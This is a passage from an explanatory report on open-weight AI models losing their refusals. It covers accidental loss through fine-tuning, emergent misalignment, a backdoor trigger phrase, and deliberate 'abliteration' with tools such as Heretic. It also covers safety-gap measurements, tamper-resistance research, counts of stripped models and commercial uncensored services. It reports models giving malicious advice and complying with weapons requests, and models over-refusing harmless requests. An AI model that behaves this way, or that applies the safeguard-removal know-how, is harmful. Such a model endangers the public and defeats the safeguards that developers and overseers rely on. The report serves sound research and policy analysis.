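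Whether the training data is new to the model also matters. Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets with ones written by the Llama model itself, then fine-tuned the model on them. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the original answers, so most of the damage came from new content or style, not from the fine-tuning process itself.

### Cheap ways to preserve safeguards

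Modest precautions should help if the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it is narrow but repairable. The easiest is LoRA, which many developers already use to save money. When Guo and colleagues trained every weight of a Llama-3.1 model on 100 Alpaca examples, the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. When they used LoRA instead, the share was 2.4 percent. The protection weakened with more data, and the LoRA version's share reached 44.8 percent after 5,000 examples.

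The 75.4 percent result overstates the risk to a competent developer. The same training cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 69 to 55 percent, and many firms would have rejected the model for that reason alone. The slower loss under LoRA is more worrying, because the general knowledge score fell by only about three points after 5,000 examples.

Developers can also add examples of refusals. Guo and colleagues found that 10 refusals were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Other teams had less success. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of highly harmful answers fell from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still well above where it started. Paramkusham mixed in preferred answers from a general collection of conversations, and harmful compliance rose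 by 9.6 points on average. Explicit refusals may work better than examples of generally good answers, but nobody has shown that ten would be enough for every model.

Choosing the training data carefully helps only a little. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on 100 Alpaca examples that earlier methods rated least likely to conflict with safety training, it still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests.

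SafeLoRA adjusts the new weights after training so that they conflict less with the original safety training. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues on a Llama model trained on mathematics, the safest version reduced harmful answers from 6.9 to 2.5 percent but also cut accuracy from 68 to 50 percent. A milder version kept almost all the accuracy, with 3.2 percent harmful answers. On a Qwen model trained on science questions, the method reduced both safety and accuracy.

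*SafeTune* (2026) introduces a free software library that combines checking a model's safeguards with repairing them. Its licence forbids using it to weaken a deployed model's safeguards. Its guidance is based on safeguard losses that its makers produced in their own experiments, and they do not know whether repairs last through further fine-tuning. None of these methods is reliable enough to replace testing the finished model.

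### When a model passes a refusal test but still behaves badly

The malicious advice described earlier, from models trained on insecure code, is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of ordinary questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1.

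Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers infer that the model learned from the intention its answers implied as well as from the code itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the resulting behaviour is broad but uneven across questions, so a short test could miss it.

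The altered models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. A developer who checked only refusals would therefore approve a model that answers innocent questions with violent advice. To catch this, the developer would also have to ask everyday questions and look for hostile, deceptive or reckless answers.

A company could cause this kind of misalignment by accident, for example by training on an archive of careless code. There is less evidence for this, because most experiments used examples written by another model. Betley and colleagues cite one set of experiments with incorrect human-written data, which produced misalignment along with considerable incoherence. Inspecting the data may not prevent the problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes models that became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned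 model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

### What a careful developer should notice, and since when

Normal quality checks give little warning that a model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, accuracy on the intended task rose in nearly every run, regardless of how safety changed. A firm that tests its booking assistant only on bookings would see an improvement and release it. Fraser and colleagues thought in 2025 that most well-intentioned developers probably did not know they were deploying models with weaker safeguards.

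A basic safety retest is cheap. Hawkins and colleagues tested 28 small models, with 2,400 prompts for each, on one rented graphics processor. Staff time for choosing questions and reading answers will probably cost more than the computing. When Fraser's team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the log recorded an automatic safety check of about 13 minutes. The fine-tuned models were safer than the original on average, which suggests that OpenAI had built protections into the service. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model gets no such check unless the software provides it.

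A useful retest uses the same questions on the original and the altered model, because a score means little without a baseline. It should cover the languages and settings that customers will use, and the developer should repeat it after each round of training. Such a test can help honest developers find accidental losses, but a good score doesn't rule out deliberate removal. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave highly harmful answers to 4.2 percent of standard test requests, but to 63.3 percent when a secret phrase followed the request.

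The case for retesting holds despite gaps in the evidence, because it does not depend on exact failure rates. Most of the open models in these experiments had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and Cao and colleagues do not extend their claims about behaviour to models that reason before answering. Automated judges did almost all the scoring. The studies of published medical and legal models measured answers to test questions rather than harm to patients or clients, so nobody knows how often accidental loss of safeguards has hurt anyone.

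Ignorance of the risk that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards gradually became a weaker excuse. Qi and colleagues posted their results in October 2023 and presented them at a major conference in 2024. By then Stanford HAI, a university institute, had published a policy brief on the danger. By 2025, a company offering a fine-tuned chatbot to the public could reasonably have been expected to know about it. The loss rates found in experiments by the end of 2026, even the 3 in 48 for exam-style data, exceed the 5 percent at which the hypothetical public assistant in the negligence example would need a retest. A hobbyist adapting a model for private use has less reason to follow the research and exposes fewer people to a model with weakened safeguards.

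Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment later, in February 2025, and their journal article appeared in January 2026. A firm that tested only refusals in early 2025 may well have taken reasonable care, but testing only refusals is harder to defend now.

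## Experiments on deliberate removal and on models built to resist it

Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves some refusals in place, but anyone who holds the weights can deliberately remove nearly all of them. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore needs to know what it could do without its refusals.

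### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, provides a way to estimate a model's safety gap. It defines "effective dangerous capabilities" as a model's capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capacity between the model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

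A direct measurement would need expert answers to questions about making weapons, and publishing such a collection would itself be dangerous. The team measured knowledge and willingness separately instead, and multiplied them. If A is the share of questions a model gets right on a test of hazardous knowledge, and C is the share of harmful requests it complies with, then

E = A × C

safety gap = E after removal − E before removal

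For biology, A comes from part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless but cover knowledge close to weapons work. The researchers recorded which option the model gave the highest probability, which measures its knowledge even if it would refuse to answer. C comes from 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. An automated judge decided whether each answer complied.

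The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3 family. The team removed the safeguards by fine-tuning each model on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The last two columns are derived from the first two.

| Parameters | Knowledge (A), before → after | Compliance (C), before → after | E, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
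| 3 billion | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

For the largest model, E was 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03 before removal and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 afterwards, a gap of 0.65. For the smallest model, E rose from 0.01 to only 0.33. Someone who tested the two models with their safeguards on would have thought them about equally safe.

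Removing the safeguards hardly changed any model's knowledge, but the larger models had more knowledge that refusals had kept out of their answers. The same treatment also made the larger models more compliant than the smaller ones, which accounts for a little under half of the difference between the smallest and largest scores.

A small gap can mean that a model has robust safeguards or that it has almost none. The gap narrows at 70 billion parameters because the model of that size already complied with 18 percent of the requests as released. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family complied with 74 percent as released, and fine-tuning made it less knowledgeable and less compliant, so its gap was negative. The score after removal is a better guide to the danger of releasing a model.

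That score depends on how the tester removes the safeguards. When Dombrowski and colleagues edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 98 percent of the requests and scored 0.73, above the 405-billion-parameter model in the table. The researchers could not produce a good version of the largest model this way. A developer that tries only one method may therefore underestimate its own model's score.

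Multiple-choice tests also overstate what weak models know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option gets 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right, so the smallest Llama's 57 percent shows little real knowledge. The true difference between small and large models is probably wider than the table suggests. E may overstate the danger of all of them, though, since a model that answers harmless questions correctly may still give poor answers to dangerous ones.

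Both model families date from 2024, and the largest open models now have several times as many parameters. The measure will not fully reflect the danger of larger models, because neither A nor C can exceed 1. A model that scores 0.95 may be far more dangerous than one that scores 0.85 if it can also plan a long project, use software and correct its own mistakes, abilities that a multiple-choice test does not measure.

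The same experiments add to the evidence on accidental removal. When the team fine-tuned the models on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, the largest Llama's compliance with the biological weapons questions still rose from 3 to 60 percent. Mixing refusals into the training data worked well for Guo and colleagues, but it evidently does not protect every model.

### What else changes when someone removes refusals

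Makers of stripped models often present them as the original model without its refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested that description on a task unrelated to harmful requests. Each week for 18 weeks, the original and stripped versions of two models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3, predicted whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Each pair received identical evidence, and each version made every prediction five times, which produced 21,600 decisions in total. No model refused the task.

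The stripped models were more optimistic, predicting a rise more often than the originals by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma pair and 7.4 points in the Qwen pair. They also wrote longer criticisms of their own decisions, with fewer words expressing uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 for Qwen and fell by 0.008 for Gemma. None of the four versions had any skill at picking shares.

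The rise in optimism was the only finding that confirmed a prediction Fafuła had registered in advance. The experiment covers one unusual task and stripped models from a single maker, so it can't show how common such changes are. The stripped Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, and Fafuła had to discard the first run and repeat it. A business that downloads a stripped model could also get a faulty file.

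Some people have legitimate reasons to accept these risks. Criminal courts deal with violent and sexual evidence, and a model that softens it in a summary could mislead a judge. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment* (2026), a study of multilingual criminal law courts, tested removing safeguards as a remedy. The share of summaries with sanitised content fell from 12.3 to 3.7 percent, and the model no longer refused any harmless requests. Scores on three general tests of ability changed by at most one point, but the score on a truthfulness test fell by 7.1 points. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5 to 55.5 percent. A court could manage the increase in harmful compliance by restricting access to the model, but the loss of truthfulness is harder to contain because it could affect the court's own work.

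### Training safeguards to survive tampering

Developers have tried to build models that are useful as released but remain unhelpful for dangerous tasks after any change an attacker could feasibly make to the weights. Some methods simulate tampering during training and adjust the weights until the simulated attack fails. These methods can still fail against real attackers, who may use a kind of tampering that the developer didn't simulate.

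Related methods, called unlearning, are meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that text on a forbidden topic produces scrambled internal signals, while the model processes other text normally. O'Brien and colleagues used it as a benchmark because earlier comparisons had found it among the most tamper-resistant methods.

Safeguards designed to resist removal have not held up well. Developers often report that theirs withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, other teams have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps at best. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*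 (2026) reports that recent published defences were weaker than earlier tests had suggested.

Users can undo such protection without meaning to. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on Wikipedia text, which has no special connection with weapons, the hazardous knowledge quickly came back, so unlearning had evidently hidden the knowledge without destroying it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

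Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning a subject, so the model cannot reveal it. In terms of the safety gap, filtering lowers A, and an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject to raise A again. Refusal training instead lowers C, which an attacker can easily raise again.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4 percent of the main training set. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final phase of training to a small classifier, which restored those about ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as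 the training.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers removed WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version of the test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not decline.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, so filtering protects against accidental loss of the safeguard as well as deliberate removal.

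Each attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined group could afford to continue for much longer. Collecting suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing, though Casper and colleagues say that nobody knows how big an obstacle this is.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but combining supplied text with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. They point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model much. However, an expert is better than a novice at finding and using such papers, and an expert model may likewise be better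 than a novice one. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

The team also trained the models on false information about biological threats, hoping to strengthen the effect of filtering. This produced no convincing improvement, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on tests of hazardous knowledge.

The main result may not carry over to the largest models. The models in the experiment were small and had no chat training, and the unfiltered one reached only about 50 percent on the standard WMDP biology test. Casper and colleagues report that a filter applied to OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that the details of implementation matter, but developers seldom publish how much they removed or how. Filtering also seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general habits such as abusive language,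 and a model that lacks knowledge of virology can still help with fraud.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger model, targeting hacking instead of biology. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October 2026 model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had nearly 3 trillion parameters. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this further training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

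Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test. The model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
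| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and doubled the number of tasks the released model failed. But the model is still a very capable hacking tool, and far more capable than its predecessor.

Cybersecurity is a harder case for filtering than biology. Few customers need a model that knows about dangerous viruses, but many want one that can find faults in code, and much of that skill carries over to attacking software. Moonshot also started from a model that had already finished its main training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Either difference could explain the smaller effect.

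Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released, so it does not test tamper resistance, or how much of the missing skill a user could restore by fine-tuning on security material. The company also cannot count on refusals to compensate. British and American government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3, and NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

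Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. According to Maier, the company holds that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's open model was already slightly better at writing attacks. Moonshot adds that defenders benefit too, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. The comparison with closed models is weak because a skill may be tolerable in a closed model, whose provider can cut customers off, and still dangerous in a downloadable one.

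### OpenAI's search for the worst case

Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI assumed that the model's safeguards would fail and tried to make it as dangerous as possible, rather than testing how well the safeguards would hold. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

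OpenAI's test is tougher than FAR.AI's safety gap method, which removes refusals and measures the knowledge a model already had. OpenAI also tried to add skill, and it included a browser to cover the case in which a model looks up information that wasn't in its training.

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could raise the larger gpt-oss model to "High" capability, the level at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level even when OpenAI used its own advanced training methods. The altered models did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was also below the threshold. OpenAI also examined whether the release would increase what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-oss might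 add slightly to biological capability. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

A result like this holds only for a limited time, because anyone who still has a copy of the model can apply methods invented after 2025. Bengio and colleagues' warning about small risks that add up also applies to comparisons with existing open models. A fixed threshold such as "High" avoids that problem, provided the company does not move it.

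Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that the companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Moonshot's comparison in October is the nearest later example, but it measured the effect of the company's own filter, not the worst an attacker could achieve.

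### What a law could demand now

Developers could obey a law requiring irremovable safeguards only by keeping their models' weights private. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make the work burdensome. The law would therefore prevent release while appearing to permit it. Legislators who want to stop the release of the most dangerous models could do so openly, with a limit on capability.

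A law might instead require a minimum level of resistance, such as withstanding a given number of fine-tuning steps. But a step takes more computation on a large model than on a small one, and a safeguard that withstands one kind of attack can fail against another. There is no standard test, and a developer could train its model to pass whichever test the law specified without making the model much safer.

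Filtering is closer to a reasonable legal duty, at least for biology. It is cheap, and a regulator could check whether a developer had done it without proving that it worked. The duty would have to apply before training starts, because a developer cannot filter data that a model has already learned from. Given the poor result with gpt-oss, lawmakers should require a documented effort and not promise the public a harmless model.

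Testing and disclosure are feasible today. OpenAI has shown that a large company can run a worst-case test before release, and FAR.AI's free toolkit can remove the safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end chips. The biggest open models are too large for the toolkit, but their developers already have the equipment to train them. Members of the FAR.AI team have urged companies to report results both with and without safeguards. A useful disclosure would give the model's scores after removal, how much effort the testers spent and which models they compared it with. The exact methods should go only to a regulator, since publishing them would help others repeat the removal.

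Disclosure would also change the legal position of people who strip refusals from models. A hobbyist can now plausibly claim not to have known that a model was dangerous without its refusals. If the developer had published a high score for the model in that state, anyone who read it and still released a stripped copy would find it much harder to deny consciously disregarding the risk, which is the test for recklessness.

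## Counts of stripped models, who makes them and why

In September 2026, 10a Labs published a count of stripped models uploaded to Hugging Face. Its researchers searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific makers had published. They found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026 and had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, sort them.

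| GPT-5's classification | Uploads |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Merges of stripped models with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

No person checked GPT-5's decisions, so nobody knows how many it got wrong. The figures count uploads, so they may include the same weights more than once. The search missed private files, files on other hosts, and files their owners had deleted beforehand.

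### Makers and redistributors

At least 1,055 accounts published original stripped models. Of these accounts, 61 percent released only one model, while 22 accounts produced 31 percent of the total. The share of new uploads based on models from Chinese developers rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. 10a Labs attributes the shift to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese models.

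Only 24 percent of makers of stripped models also redistribute models. Redistributors compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. The largest takes requests from the public and has hosted about 3,000 discussions of those requests. The second chose models whose descriptions contained words associated with missing safeguards. The smallest converts models of every kind, and stripped models are a minor part of its collection of more than 26,000.

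Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but much of that is due to a few popular makers. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9, and some originals may have no copies.

Deleting an original leaves these copies in place because each is a complete model under a different account. Copies also spread to sites that Hugging Face does not control. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of such models and their use in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched five other hosting sites for 11,598 models from Hugging Face and found about a third of them.

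A few accounts do most of the copying, so a host would take down far more files by removing three large redistributors than by removing three makers. One of these redistributors has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs says the same models are still available elsewhere, which is likely, but it does not say how many.

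### What an automated tool changed

Until late 2025, editing the refusals out of a model required understanding its internals and writing some code. A free tool called Heretic then reduced the job to a single command. Makers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before November 2025. In the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

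The timing is good evidence that Heretic mattered. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's output. Growth had seemed to be slowing just before then. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), whose data ended in early September, reported a slowdown and linked it to a shortage of notable new models to modify.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, makers used it for about 183 of the 338 models a month and other methods for the remaining 155, which is still well above the earlier total of 89. Some makers do not name their method, so Heretic's true share may be higher. The earlier total may also be too low, because models from 2024 have had more time to disappear.

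The tool seems to have kept existing users interested as well as attracting new ones. About 49 percent of its users published only one model with it, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who used fine-tuning. One account worked through 72 model families in 79 days.

### Applications and what they reveal about intent

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications built on stripped models. It found 1,643 projects that used such a model, recommended one or selected one by default. People started about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

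The acceleration began in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared, so the surge in supply cannot have started it. 10a Labs points to Ollama, a program that can install a model from its own catalogue with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the projects, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the projects use a single family of stripped models that is readily available through Ollama. Developers evidently choose what is easy to install, although better coding assistants may also have helped them start more projects of every kind.

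10a Labs classified 411 of the projects, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, so none counted as harmless. About 16 percent of the projects process documents, and a program that uses a stripped model to summarise contracts would be classified as ambiguous at best.

The malicious category is also broad. It covers hacking, fraud, malware and "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of adult fiction. The researchers found 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators. Even if all of those were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 projects were something else.

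Such a classification can show what a project's author designed and advertised, but not how people use the project or how many do. A security tester may run a hacking tool with the permission of the company under attack, and a fraudster may prefer a plain chatbot from the ambiguous group. The projects averaged about seven stars each on GitHub, where users can star projects they like. Criminals who write their own software also have little reason to publish it.

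Other researchers found very different proportions. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues read through 229 GitHub projects based on such models and judged most to be benign and only 14, or 6 percent, malicious. All 14 offered adult role-play or stories. The same team judged 43 of 52 online services, or 83 percent, malicious, again mostly for adult role-play, but it had found them through directories of adult chatbots and searches for words such as "uncensored". The malicious share therefore depends on where researchers look and whether they count sexual fiction.

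### Why the totals differ

Published counts of stripped models range from 3,471 to more than 12,000, mainly because researchers count different things. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for a list of words and found 8,608 uploads, counting originals and copies together. The list included "roleplay", so the search could pick up models designed for interactive fiction that still refuse dangerous requests.

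Lin and colleagues trained a program on labelled examples to infer, from a model's description and ancestry, whether it lacked safeguards. For instance, if someone had fine-tuned a model on data with the refusals deleted, the program could infer that the model probably lacked safeguards, even if nobody had noted this in its description. The team tested 84 of the models it had identified and confirmed that all lacked adequate safeguards.

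This method can find models that a word search would miss, but it also includes models that never had safeguards to strip. The most downloaded model in the study, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer released without moderation. Compressed copies make up 8,647 of the study's 11,598 models. Excluding them leaves 2,951, much closer to 10a Labs' count of originals.

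Journalists have used the host's labels to count stripped models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, reports more than 6,000 models listed as "abliterated", the usual name for models with refusals edited out of the weights. There were about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports a slightly higher figure for July 2026, using a wider set of labels.

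| Source | Date of count | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Originals, copies, and models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Originals and copies that match a list of words |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | Originals only |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as "abliterated" |
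| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" |

The rows of the table don't form a trend, since each uses a different definition. The growth figures from 10a Labs are more useful because the researchers applied one method to the whole period.

Downloads give a better idea of reach than the number of uploads. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, and five accounts served 60.6 percent of them. By comparison, one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million alone. Hugging Face does not publish figures per user, and someone who runs a model on several rented machines may download it separately to each one.

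A label is also weak evidence of how thoroughly the maker removed the refusals. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. 10a Labs cites an early version of the paper, in which compliance among the modified models was 74.1 percent. The exact figures need checking against a two-page correction that the journal published in January 2026. Some of the requests tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, and answering those is not dangerous in the way that giving instructions for a crime is. In tests by Lin and colleagues, models without safeguards answered 69 percent of harmful requests, and models with safeguards answered 23 percent.

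### The reasons makers give

Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions and tags of their 11,598 models for stated purposes. Makers advertised 44 percent of the models for uncensored content in general, 30 percent for adult role-play, 7 percent for unrestricted coding and 4 percent for offensive cybersecurity. A model could have several purposes, and copies often repeat the original's description, which gives popular originals more weight in these figures. Even so, makers clearly advertise adult role-play much more often than hacking.

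Some makers object to refusals on principle. Heretic's developer told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. The developer compares AI models to search engines and argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

The complaint has some basis, since the criminal courts study found that models refuse harmless requests. But the comparison with a search engine fits only a small model that mostly repeats public information. A tool that suppresses refusals in general removes refusals about weapons along with those about opinion and fiction, and an objection to companies policing opinion or fiction does not justify removing the refusals about weapons.

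Security work is another common reason for stripping models, because testers need to imitate attackers and a model that refuses to write an exploit is of limited use to them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. A researcher at a counterterrorism centre added that police might use them to simulate attacks. Most of these uses do not require publishing the model.

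Profit is the most obvious motive. About 71 percent of the online services that Lin and colleagues studied charged by subscription or sold credits. One erotic role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and sold memberships at $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Venice.ai charges 20 cents per million tokens of input for its general stripped model and 50 cents for a role-play version. It also sells access to a model stripped with Heretic, a free tool made by a critic of large AI companies.

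These motives can overlap, and the evidence for them is uneven. The people who explain their motives to reporters have a tool or service to promote. Little is known about the hundreds of makers who uploaded one model and stopped.

### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, a Californian startup founded in 2025, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". On August 31, 2026, it launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released earlier that month. According to Wright, the company promoted it for "offensive cyber" and testing AI agents. It seems aimed at developers annoyed by refusals from mainstream models, especially Anthropic's Fable 5, which had turned down harmless questions about biology and computer security.

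In SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models*, the co-founder explains that defenders need to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible". The company's website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, lists security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors as intended customers. The company also offers to generate training data that other models refuse to write.

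Customers use the model through a browser or connect their own software to it, so the company keeps the weights and could watch for misuse and close accounts. A spokesperson told Wright that its models already refuse to write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. If the company can keep those refusals, it could also keep others, such as refusals to help with biological weapons.

Instead, the company leaves most of the rules to its customers. An optional "Policy Gateway" lets them decide which requests the system should allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or pass to a person. This would help a bank that wants to control its staff, but a customer with bad intentions can choose permissive rules. The service keeps no customer data by default, which protects privacy but makes abuse harder to investigate.

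The company claims that its method leaves GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding abilities unchanged. Customers have reason to test that claim on their own work, because stripped models became more optimistic than the originals in Fafuła's stock market experiment.

Critics of the launch included Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called it alarming that American companies could sell "dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that the company released a cheaper version in October, the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. A lower price helps attackers as much as it helps small security firms working on such flaws.

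### No count of accidental losses

None of these sources counts models that lost their safeguards by accident. Most of the searches depend on makers' labels, which such models lack. Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models when Sokhansanj collected the data, so the 8,608 in that study were about 0.4 percent of the total. An unknown number of the others may have weakened safeguards.

The method used by Lin and colleagues could count some models that lost their safeguards by accident, but would not distinguish them from models stripped on purpose. It treats training on data without refusals as a sign that a model lacks safeguards. The creators of the dataset its models used most often, in 87 cases, had deliberately deleted refusals from it. A developer might choose that dataset for the quality of its conversations without knowing about the deletion, and the resulting model would still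 be counted.

To estimate how common accidental loss of safeguards is, researchers would have to draw a random sample of ordinary fine-tuned models and compare each one's refusals with those of the original model. Khan and colleagues' study of 100 models comes closest, but it was not designed to estimate a rate for all models on Hugging Face.

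## Tests and incident records of harm from stripped models

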